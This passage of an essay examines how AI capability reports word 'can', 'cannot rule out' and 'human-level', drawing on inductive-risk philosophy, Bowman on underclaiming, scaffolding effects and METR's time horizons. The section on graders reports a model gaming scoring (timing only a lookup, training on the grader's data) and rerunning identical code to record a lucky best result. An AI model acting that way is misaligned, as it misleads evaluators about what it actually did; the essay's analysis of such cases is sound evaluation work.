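Jeffrey thought that neither reporter should write either sentence. A scientist's proper job, on this view, is to report the probability and accept nothing.

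Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. Whether that is probable enough depends on who will get the vaccine, which the claim about the batch doesn't specify. It may be probable enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. Any single verdict will be wrong for one of them, and a verdict that suits the strictest user will be wrong for everybody else. But if the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can weigh the consequences of being wrong. In the same way, the two reporters could both have written "5%" and let readers decide what to do.

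Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has to accept the claim that it is 5%, and that claim could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept claims about probabilities any more than other claims, but he still ranked Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for the view. He also admitted that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

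*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* sides with Jeffrey and argues that a scientist can assign a probability without first accepting a further claim about it. It also suggests handling borderline cases, such as the liver slides, by calculating the result with all of them counted one way and then the other. The report on the bacterium would then give a success rate of 6% to 15%, and the graders wouldn't have to decide how to count the borderline cases.

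Mistakes about probabilities often matter less than mistakes about plain claims. If the right figure is 6% instead of 5%, hardly anyone will act differently. But a reader whose limit is 1% needs to know whether the figure is 0.5% or 2%, and tests of AI models seem unlikely to support that much precision. Testers can find a success rate by counting, but to estimate the probability that a model *has* a capability, they must first decide whether their prompts were good enough and whether the tasks were realistic enough. Brown makes a similar point about science in general in *For Values in Science*, arguing that these earlier decisions are too many and too complex for researchers to pass them all on to the user.

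Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept claims, but denied that they need moral values to do it. In *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, Levi (1962) argues that modern statistics does not force us to equate accepting a claim with acting on it. In *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, Audi (1982) defends a similar distinction using Rudner's example of a drug. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, consider the evidence barely sufficient, and still oppose giving it to the public. According to Audi, Levi held that scientists committed to the "canons of inference", the general standards of scientific reasoning, need make no further value judgements. Levi's first paper on the subject left open whether those standards would set the same minimum probability for everyone to accept a claim.

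If AI evaluators agreed to write that a model "lacks" a capability whenever they were at least 90% sure, both of the invented reporters would write it, whatever they thought about the consequences, and neither would if the standard were 99%. An agreed standard also makes it harder for a developer to require less evidence as a launch date approaches.

But someone has to choose between 90% and 99%. Levi's supporters can say that purely scientific aims decide this, as they might in physics. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* gives the discovery of the Higgs boson as a case where physicists decided what to believe without value judgements. That is plausible for deciding what to believe, but a developer publishes the statements in a system card for other people to rely on. Douglas raises this objection against leaving the consequences to the users of science. People treat scientists'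 statements as authoritative, so those statements can cause harm if they are wrong. When everyone knows that the word "lacks" may decide whether a model gets safeguards, the choice between 90% and 99% is hard to justify without mentioning the consequences of being wrong.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) offers the most useful reply for people who write capability reports. It argues that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, as certain as the fact that plutonium is toxic or that Africa is larger than Australia. They don't have to choose between unhedged claims or put a probability on everything. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells politicians which results of a policy are consistent with current knowledge and which ones scientists can exclude, then lets them decide how much risk to take. He also gives a real example, the guidance for authors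 at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a kind of statement for each. At the lowest level, authors may report only that scientists understand a process poorly. Betz defends the value-free ideal because he wants elected institutions, not a handful of experts, to set a society's goals.

Douglas argued in a 2009 book that a statement of uncertainty can itself be mistaken, and that dismissing this second uncertainty as unimportant "is always a moral judgment". Betz quotes this passage and replies that some hedged claims involve no uncertainty worth worrying about. Betz seems right. If a model's test results are mixed and anyone can inspect them, "these tests don't settle whether the model can do it" is about as safe as the claim about Africa.

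The hedged claim may also be of little use. Brown describes a trade-off between certainty and informativeness, and argues that how far to hedge depends on what people need the claim for, so the choice still involves values. Officials who must decide by Friday whether a company may release a model learn little from "it is possible that the model could help someone build a weapon", because they could have said that before anyone tested the model. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also concludes that science advisers can't, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements, and *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* denies that the climate panel avoids them. Betz accepts that harm from value-free advice would be a reason not to give it, but objects that critics have offered no detailed evidence of such harm.

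Betz's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that every statement a scientist makes must involve moral values, because a reporter can nearly always find some sentence that is neutral in grounds. That doesn't mean the reporter should publish only that sentence, since leaving out the likelier possibilities has consequences too.

### "No evidence that", "cannot rule out" and "can"

Capability reports already contain many hedges of the kind Betz recommends. One of his examples, "We have not been able to refute", is close to "could not rule out", which Bengio and colleagues use about tests of whether AI could help someone with biological weapons.

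"We found no evidence that the model can write malware" is true after 50 failures, after 5,000 and, strictly speaking, even if nobody looked. Douglas describes the same problem with the rats. With only 50 animals at each dose, the study could not detect a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate, so a dose with no observed effect might still have caused cancer. A rise that small matters a great deal when regulators apply the result to millions of people, and a one per cent success rate at writing malware would matter for a model that millions of people could ask for it.

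"We cannot rule out that the model can write malware" has a different weakness. If ruling something out requires certainty, nobody can do it, and the sentence is true of every model. If it only requires getting *p* below some limit, whether the sentence is true depends on the limit. When *p* is 5%, the reporter with a limit of 50% can rule the capability out, but the reporter with a limit of 1% can't. The phrase sounds like a modest remark about the evidence, and unless the report states the limit, readers can't tell that it also depends on how bad the reporter thinks a mistake would be.

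After a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, its developers could write that they found no evidence of the capability, and a critic could write that the tests can't rule it out. Both statements can be true, but they would probably give readers opposite impressions. Adding "in 50 attempts" to each would bring those impressions closer together.

Saying that a model "can" do a task seems to need less evidence than saying it "cannot", since one success proves that the model can do the task at least once, although readers usually expect "can" to mean more than that. Which error is worse depends on the task. Wrongly saying that a model can diagnose skin cancer is usually worse than wrongly saying it cannot, because patients may rely on it. With writing malware, wrongly saying "cannot" is usually worse. So a cautious reporter will demand a lot of evidence before saying "can" about diagnosis or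 "cannot" about malware.

Some skills, such as finding flaws in software, are both useful and dangerous. A bank that relies on a model to check its own code will suffer if the model can't in fact find flaws, while a bank that plans its defences on the assumption that attackers can't use the model to find them will suffer if it can. Like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, the two banks need different standards of evidence, so no single cautious verdict suits both.

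### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Overclaiming means stating that an AI system can do more than the evidence supports, and underclaiming means stating that it can do less. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, written when language models were far weaker than they are now, Bowman (2021) disputed the common assumption that it is more careful to credit a system with less. Bowman worked in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, and thought that colleagues had reacted to years of hype by underclaiming.

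One of the paper's examples is a 2017 study in which Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled leading systems but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that version, making about half as many errors. The 2017 result was sound, but in 2020 an award-winning paper still cited it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

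Slow research makes this mistake easy. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the limits of language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model newer than the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, a model from 2018. Newer models could be much better. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

Other underclaims came from tests that researchers built to defeat a particular model. If the writers keep only the questions that the model gets wrong, the model will score zero however good it is. Even a careful person could score zero on a test built against them in the same way, because people disagree about the right answers to some questions.

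Bowman expected underclaiming to do harm in two ways. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and it may then ignore them when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Governments and researchers who think current systems are weak will also be slow to prepare for stronger ones.

Under the rule above, someone who always prefers the deflating sentence is behaving as if M were tiny. If they think a false alarm is nine times as bad as a false reassurance, their limit is 9/10, so they will write "the model lacks this capability" even when there is an 85% chance that the model has it. Bowman argues that M is larger than such writers suppose, even for abilities that aren't dangerous in themselves.

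Bowman also objects to hype, and calls a 2018 claim that machine translation had reached human parity a severe overstatement. But he proposes a rule of thumb only for failures. Anyone who reports one should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. He deliberately offers no matching rule for successes, because developers try to keep a model's successes in the next generation and fix its failures.

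Bowman's warning about out-of-date failures has held up well. He wrote of progress "over many years or decades", and models have improved much faster than that phrase suggests. Gringras and Salahshoor found that many abstracts still draw conclusions about "AI" in general, the habit Bowman criticised.

Bowman's reason for treating successes differently looks weaker now. Contamination can inflate scores, as it probably did on the grade-school maths problems, so a reported success can also mislead readers about how a model will do on the next test. The harm from underclaiming is also uncertain, since Bowman argued that researchers would lose credibility but did not measure whether they had.

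The safest claims in this dispute are about performance. It is still true, as it was in 2021, that BERT did slightly worse than chance on this test. Anyone who inferred from that result that language models lack common sense would have had to explain DeBERTa's later score of 96%.

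## What "the model can do it" means

BERT's old score is safe to report, but most people read a capability report to learn what a model *can* do, including on tasks nobody has given it yet.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt philosophers' accounts of human abilities to explain what it means to say that a model can do something. Success has to be reliable, so they reject the simplest proposal, that a model can do anything it has done once. Their counterexample is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. With enough luck UNIFORM would print a correct proof, but hardly anyone would say that it can do mathematics.

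Failures can also mislead. In another of their invented examples, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in bad light. A model may likewise fail because of a clumsy prompt. Defining ability as reliable success under *some* conditions would allow for such failures, but it would also count accidental successes. If a user tells a chatbot to answer "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, it will answer correctly whether or not it can add.

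Their definition deals with all three problems. A model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the relevant questions whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X. They call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions. Anyone applying the definition has to decide what counts as trying, how reliable the model must be, which conditions to allow and what counts as success. Facts about the model may settle these questions, or the answers may depend on what the report is for.

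### Trying

Harding and Sharadin check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. The chatbot that always answers "57" fails the first check. Researchers have tested real models in a similar way. BERT did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using three shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote questions on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

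The results of these checks are facts about the model, but which questions are relevant depends on the purpose of the person asking. If Kevin has memorised a few hundred vases, he lacks a general ability to detect forgeries, but an auctioneer who handles only those vases could sensibly employ him.

Whether a model tries also matters when developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is not a failed attempt, so it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin admit that their definition has trouble with training so effective that no prompt would ever produce an attempt. Most people would say that such training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. No developer has training that effective, and with real models the right prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back.

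### Success once in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts. Whether that is any use depends mostly on the cost of checking. If *r* is the success rate, it takes 1/*r* attempts on average to get one success. If each attempt costs *a* and each check costs *c*, the average cost of a success is therefore

(*a* + *c*) / *r*

An attacker who wants code that breaks into a server can have a program run each of a model's attempts and check whether it works. If one attempt in a hundred works, and each attempt and its check cost ten cents, a working attack costs about $10. An accountant who wants a correct tax return has to read each one the model produces. If that takes an hour, worth $100, a correct return costs about $10,000 at the same success rate. Preparing the return by hand might cost $300, so the model is worth using only if at least a third of its returns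 are correct.

We would naturally tell the attacker that the model "can" do the task and the accountant that it "can't", although the success rate is the same. Harding and Sharadin accept this in a footnote, saying that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability and that a single success may be enough to cause concern in the case of hate speech. Other researchers include the threshold in their definitions as a variable. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance reaches a baseline τ, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible above a bound δ, which can be any number greater than 0 and up to 1.

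One solution is to change the subject of the sentence from the model to the person using it. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware with a model that can't create it on its own. A reporter could then write that the model can't reliably do the task but that an attacker with the model can. This seems the clearest wording for the attacker's case, though someone still has to decide that what attackers can do is worth reporting.

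An average can also hide the difference that matters to these two users. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's ceiling, the share of tasks it solves on at least one attempt, from its floor, the share it solves every time. The attacker cares about the ceiling, while the accountant would like a high floor. In one of the paper's made-up cases, a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine at least once but none all four times, so its ceiling is 90% and its floor is 0%.

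Developers already use different rules to decide whether a model can do a task. When the AI developer Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it set a pass mark of 50% on 45 hard software problems, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21.24 problems on average, just short of the 22.5 it needed. For hacking challenges in the same system card, Anthropic reported whether the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fall far below the software pass mark, but it would have a 79% chance of solving a hacking challenge within that limit. Both rules are reasonable for their purposes, because employers need reliable work while an attacker needs to get in only once.

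### Which setup counts

The definition allows any conditions in which the model tries and succeeds. Applying it requires someone to decide where the model ends and its conditions begin, so purpose may enter even though whether such conditions exist seems to be a matter of fact. Engineers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Harding and Sharadin count simple scaffolding as part of the conditions, and suggest that very complex scaffolding creates a new model. They describe the boundary as largely a matter of convention.

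The choice of setup can change a description a great deal. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, one table covers a test in which models speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, 200-fold with 8 hours and 300-fold with 40 hours. The table gives each model's best result:

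| Model | Standard scaffold | Experimental scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× | none given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190× | 427× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399× | none given |

Opus 4.6 falls just short of the mark for a day's work with the standard scaffold, but passes the mark for a full week's work with the experimental one. It is the weakest of the three models when they all use the standard scaffold, yet its 427 with the experimental scaffold is the highest number in the table. The table can't show which model is best under the best conditions, because only Opus 4.6 has a figure for the experimental scaffold.

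When Anthropic first published the two figures, it took them as a sign of "some capability overhang constrained by current tooling", meaning that the model already had the ability and the standard scaffold had hidden it. Harding and Sharadin's approach supports this reading, since they recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best. But the figures don't show that Opus 4.6 can reliably reach 427, because they are all best results.

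Large effects of this kind appear in more than one test. Gringras and Salahshoor cite 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some tasks than changing the model version.

Which figure to quote depends on who will use the model. A customer with only the standard scaffold should expect something closer to 190. Someone assessing the danger from a well-funded attacker should assume that the attacker will build a better one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether they have shown that their elicitation matches what likely attackers would do. One developer got 50% because it listed suitable methods but never connected them to the efforts of real attackers.

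Harding and Sharadin give the example of a content filter. If the filter blocks every harmful reply before users see it, the model still keeps its general ability to produce those replies. "It can't produce hate speech" would then be true of the product but false of the model, and the difference would become urgent if someone stole the model without the filter.

### When the model beats the grader

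A model can score well without doing what the testers wanted. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it grader gaming when a model does this by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview gamed the grader in two ways that the company had not seen before in these evaluations. When asked to make a training program run faster, it moved the computation outside the timed section, so only a lookup was timed. On a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on that data. Anthropic excluded such trials from the final scores.

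*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns evaluators not to confuse a criterion, the quality they care about, with the metric that stands in for it. On the training task, the metric was the recorded time and the criterion was a faster program. The testers' intention determines which of them defines success, not any fact about the program. NIST accordingly says that tasks and scoring rules must capture "the evaluator's intent".

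But people want different things from a model, so they can disagree about whether it succeeded. NIST also found models that crashed servers by flooding them with requests when they were supposed to exploit a particular weakness. That is a failure if the question is whether the model can find the weakness, but a success to a criminal who wants the server offline.

Even testers who agree that exploits don't count have to decide what to do with them. An invented run of 100 trials has 40 honest successes, 20 honest failures and 40 exploits:

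- If exploits count as failures, the success rate is 40%.
- If the testers drop them, it is 40 out of 60, or 67%.
- If exploits count as successes, it is 80%.

With a real model the gap was much wider. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted exploits as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The lowest estimate had a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.

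Harding and Sharadin's procedure favours dropping the exploits, because it discards every output that wasn't an attempt at the task. That is fair if the model exploits graders at random. If it does so mainly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly, the remaining trials are too easy and the result is too high. Counting exploits as failures avoids this problem, but it measures something different, which is how often a user will get an honest solution. That is probably more useful to someone about to rely on the model.

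Some cases are harder to classify. In one session, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best. That run was measured correctly, but the program hadn't become any faster. Luck of that size, about 1.4%, couldn't explain the difference between 190 and 427, but it shows that any table of best results can include gains that come from repeated measurement.

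### A theory behind the score

Jo and Wilson argue that even after testers have agreed on all this and have a clean list of right and wrong answers, they still need an explicit theory of capability to interpret it. Most AI evaluations use what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Capability is then the average score over all the questions, with every question counting equally.

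Many designers of school tests prefer item response theory, in which questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose a test has four questions, two of which separate candidates twice as sharply as the others. Model A solves the two sharper questions and model B solves the other two, so both score 50%. In the standard version of the theory, the estimate of ability depends on the total weight of the solved questions, and a question's weight is how sharply it separates candidates. If the sharper questions weigh 2 each and the others 1, A's total is 4 and B's is 2, so A counts as more capable.

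Jo and Wilson tried several theories on seven small open models and eight tasks. The two theories above ranked the models in much the same order, which suggests that a reader who only wants a ranking can often ignore the difference. They disagreed more about how far apart the models were. Estimates of particular skills also depended on which skills the evaluators assumed. Adding "world knowledge" to the list markedly raised the estimates for social reasoning, even though the models' answers were the same. Missing knowledge could now explain some wrong answers that had previously counted against social reasoning.

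Developers may reply that they need a quick number to guide the next day's work, and that a rough average is good enough. Jo and Wilson don't object to that use, but they worry about what happens when others repeat the number as a claim about progress or safety. They propose an "evaluation card" on which evaluators would explain what a higher score is supposed to mean.

### Writing the conditions out

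Someone could accept all of this and conclude that reporters should stop saying "can". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and calls it "clearly observable and measurable". On this view, "the model succeeds at rate *r* under conditions *C*" is a factual claim, whatever anyone hopes or fears about the model.

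That is correct, and it helps a lot. "In Anthropic's tests, the best speedup by Claude Opus 4.6 was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one" is neutral in wording and between parties. *C* can also include the rule for handling exploits, so METR's three estimates don't conflict. A claim about a long-run rate still carries inductive risk, but the reporter can give an interval.

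The form of the sentence doesn't determine which *r* and *C* to report. A developer could publish only the 190, or only the 427, and either sentence would be true. Publishing both is better, and a large table of setups and success rates would be better still. But every setup costs money to test and the number of possible setups is unlimited, so any table reflects someone's view of which conditions matter.

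A sentence of this kind also describes performance, but readers want to know what will happen under their own conditions. An accountant whose software uses neither of Anthropic's scaffolds has to judge whether the results will hold for that software. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests stating a capability "over domain A", where A is an explicit set of inputs on which the model reliably shows it. The claim is then general enough to be useful to the accountant, provided their work falls inside the domain.

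Once a report states its purpose, the facts usually determine whether "can" applies. For the accountant, the costs of checking and of doing the work by hand determined that the success rate must be at least a third. But the facts can't determine whose purpose the report should serve. If a bank tested a model under the accountant's conditions and a government institute tested it under the attacker's, both could report accurate figures, yet the bank could write "cannot" where the institute writes "can".

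## "Human-level", "expert-level" and "superhuman"

The accountant could say how reliable a model had to be because they knew what it would cost to have a person do the work. Capability reports often make the comparison with people for the reader, and call a model "human-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman". People differ, so the result depends on which people the testers recruited and how they treated those people, even though the labels seem to replace a judgement about what is good enough with a fact about human beings.

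### Five choices behind a human baseline

In the invented example, the model solved 78 problems at the first attempt, while the graduates averaged 65 and the specialists 85. Besides choosing the people, testers have to decide how to train and pay them, how much time and which tools to allow, whether to report the average or the best, and what to do about people who give up. Some more invented figures show how these choices can move the human score past 78:

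| Human baseline | Score | The model's 78 is |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 graduates, one hour | 65 | above |
| The same, with a day's practice and a bonus for correct answers | 76 | above |
| The same, with three hours and web search as well | 83 | below |
| The best of the 20 graduates in the one-hour test | 92 | below |
| The 16 graduates who did not give up in the one-hour test | 80 | below |
| The average specialist | 85 | below |
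| The weakest specialist | 74 | above |

Four graduates gave up almost at once and averaged 5. The other sixteen averaged 80, so the overall average was 65. An employer who wants to know what ordinary recruits would produce has a reason to count the four, because some recruits will give up too, while a researcher who wants to know how hard the problems are for someone who tries has a reason to leave them out.

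Evaluators can also easily give the model an advantage without noticing. Its score of 91 with ten attempts beats the specialists' 85, but each specialist had only one attempt. A fairer comparison would be with the share of problems that at least one of ten specialists solved, which might be 97.

### "PhD-level" and "gold medal"

Much of the talk of "PhD-level" AI goes back to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry (Rein et al., 2023). Experts who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant subject got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from outside the subject got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. A system built on GPT-4 scored 39%, which was better than the skilled outsiders but much worse than the experts.

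In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored people with PhDs on a subset of these questions, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert on any topic. No one is an expert on every topic, as the 34% score suggests. And people earn doctorates by doing years of original research, and a multiple-choice test can't measure the ability to do that.

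"Gold medal" is a more exact label. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for gold that year. Readers might still wrongly assume that the models had matched professional mathematicians, but they can look up who the human competitors were (the best school-age mathematicians from over a hundred countries), how long they had (two sessions of four and a half hours) and what share of them won gold (about a tenth).

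Most human baselines come with much less information. In a position paper, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that researchers neither collect baselines rigorously enough nor document them well enough to support firm claims about "super-human" performance. They still think users and policymakers need human baselines to interpret results, and they offer a checklist for designing and reporting them.

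### METR's time horizon

The best-known human comparison in AI testing, METR's time horizon, uses people's working times instead of their scores.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest takes eight hours and requires a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. METR timed skilled professionals who averaged about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

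On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. METR measured each task's length by the geometric mean of the successful times only, so a task with successful attempts of one hour and four hours counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks it had no human times, so researchers estimated them.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results. In slightly rearranged form, it is

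p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining number, h, is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The curve is the one that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give for capability, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A reporter who required 80% reliability could therefore give the same model a horizon of one hour instead of four. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

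METR estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months in between. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### What "4 hours 49 minutes" does not mean

The chart of these horizons became famous, and people drew large conclusions from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that posts about the chart usually imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. In January 2026, METR published a note in which one of the paper's main authors tried to correct such readings.

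The figure of 4 hours 49 minutes refers to the human labour that Opus 4.5 replaces, not to how long it can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people. Users also can't safely hand over every task shorter than that, since the model will fail on many of them and some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Because the interval was wide, the author had "no idea" whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5.

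The figure applies only to tasks like the ones METR used. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model uses a computer by looking at the screen. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even a 50% success rate is easy to misread. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user's chance of success on a particular task may therefore be far from 50%.

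The most important qualification is that METR's professionals were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

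"The model can do a day's work" may be true if the worker is a freelancer on their first day and false if the worker wrote the code. Both are professionals, and no statistical test can determine which of them should be the human baseline. A company needs to compare the model with the workers it is thinking of replacing, whether those are freelancers or senior staff.

### The horizon of a human being

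METR also recorded people's failures, so anyone can fit the same curve to the humans. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum analysis, reports a 50% horizon of 98 minutes for the professionals, which is shorter than GPT-5's by METR's own method.

This result shows that 50% is not a human standard of reliability. The time horizon compares a model with human speed, but METR chose the success rate and applies it to everyone. The result doesn't mean that programmers are unable to do tasks longer than an hour and a half. METR says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and it regards their success rates as a weak guide to what well-motivated people could do.

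*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead comparing a model's reliability with that of humans on tasks of the same length. Its horizon is the task length at which the two are equally reliable, with the model more reliable on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. For GPT-5, this is about four and a half hours. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

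The new measure, "as reliable as people", is closer to what most readers understand by "human-level", but it depends heavily on the weakest part of the data. When METR released its results for Opus 4.5, the model's curve had become almost parallel to the human one, so the point where they cross moved out to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The analysis warns against taking that number literally. It also calculates that if better-motivated people succeeded on half of the sixteen-hour tasks, rather than the 22% on METR's human curve, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes.

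Both calculations used the same answers from the model. The assumption about how hard some contractors could have tried determined whether the model had passed human level on tasks of every practical length or only on tasks of about half an hour.

### How much the other choices matter

METR left out failed human attempts when it measured the length of tasks. If someone gives up on a problem after six hours, it probably takes more than six hours, so counting failures would increase the estimated task lengths and raise the horizons of the models that solve those tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) puts the increase at 28% to 47%. Using faster people would have the opposite effect. METR also used the geometric mean, and the arithmetic mean would have made the average task about 25% longer.

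In March 2026 METR published a study of its own modelling choices, with particular attention to Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| What METR changed | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 h 59 min |
| Treated every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Left out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
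| Left out public tasks and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is strange because METR gave the model extra successes, yet its horizon fell. Opus 4.6 had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to slope gently to fit those failures, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length.

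The drop in the third row came mostly from five research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. The adjustment for errors is also larger than it may look. METR estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so METR's figures for the longest tasks are probably too high. METR stresses that nobody knows exactly how much to correct for this.

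Not all of these choices involve values. METR tested different curves by hiding some of the results and checking which curve predicted them best. One that gave all models the same slope did slightly better than the rest, and that accuracy is enough reason to prefer it, whatever one hopes or fears about AI. There is no similar test of whether AI should be compared with a freelancer or a maintainer.

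The trend is much more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. When METR (2026) replaced its original tasks with a larger set, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would not change. But the doubling time would be wrong if the errors grew proportionally larger on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

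A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if the past trend is secure, future progress remains uncertain. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four models of progress fit the existing results equally well but gave very different forecasts.

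### A working week that few people have timed

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those tasks would take humans. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were far above that limit.

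METR published new results on November 20, 2026, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It also reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. So METR can still tell that current models are far ahead of last year's, but the figure of "a working week" now rests largely on opinion about how long people would need.

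It would be hard to do much better. Timing one professional on a forty-hour task costs a week's pay, and half of the people who try it may fail. By the time METR had timed enough people, the models would be out of date.

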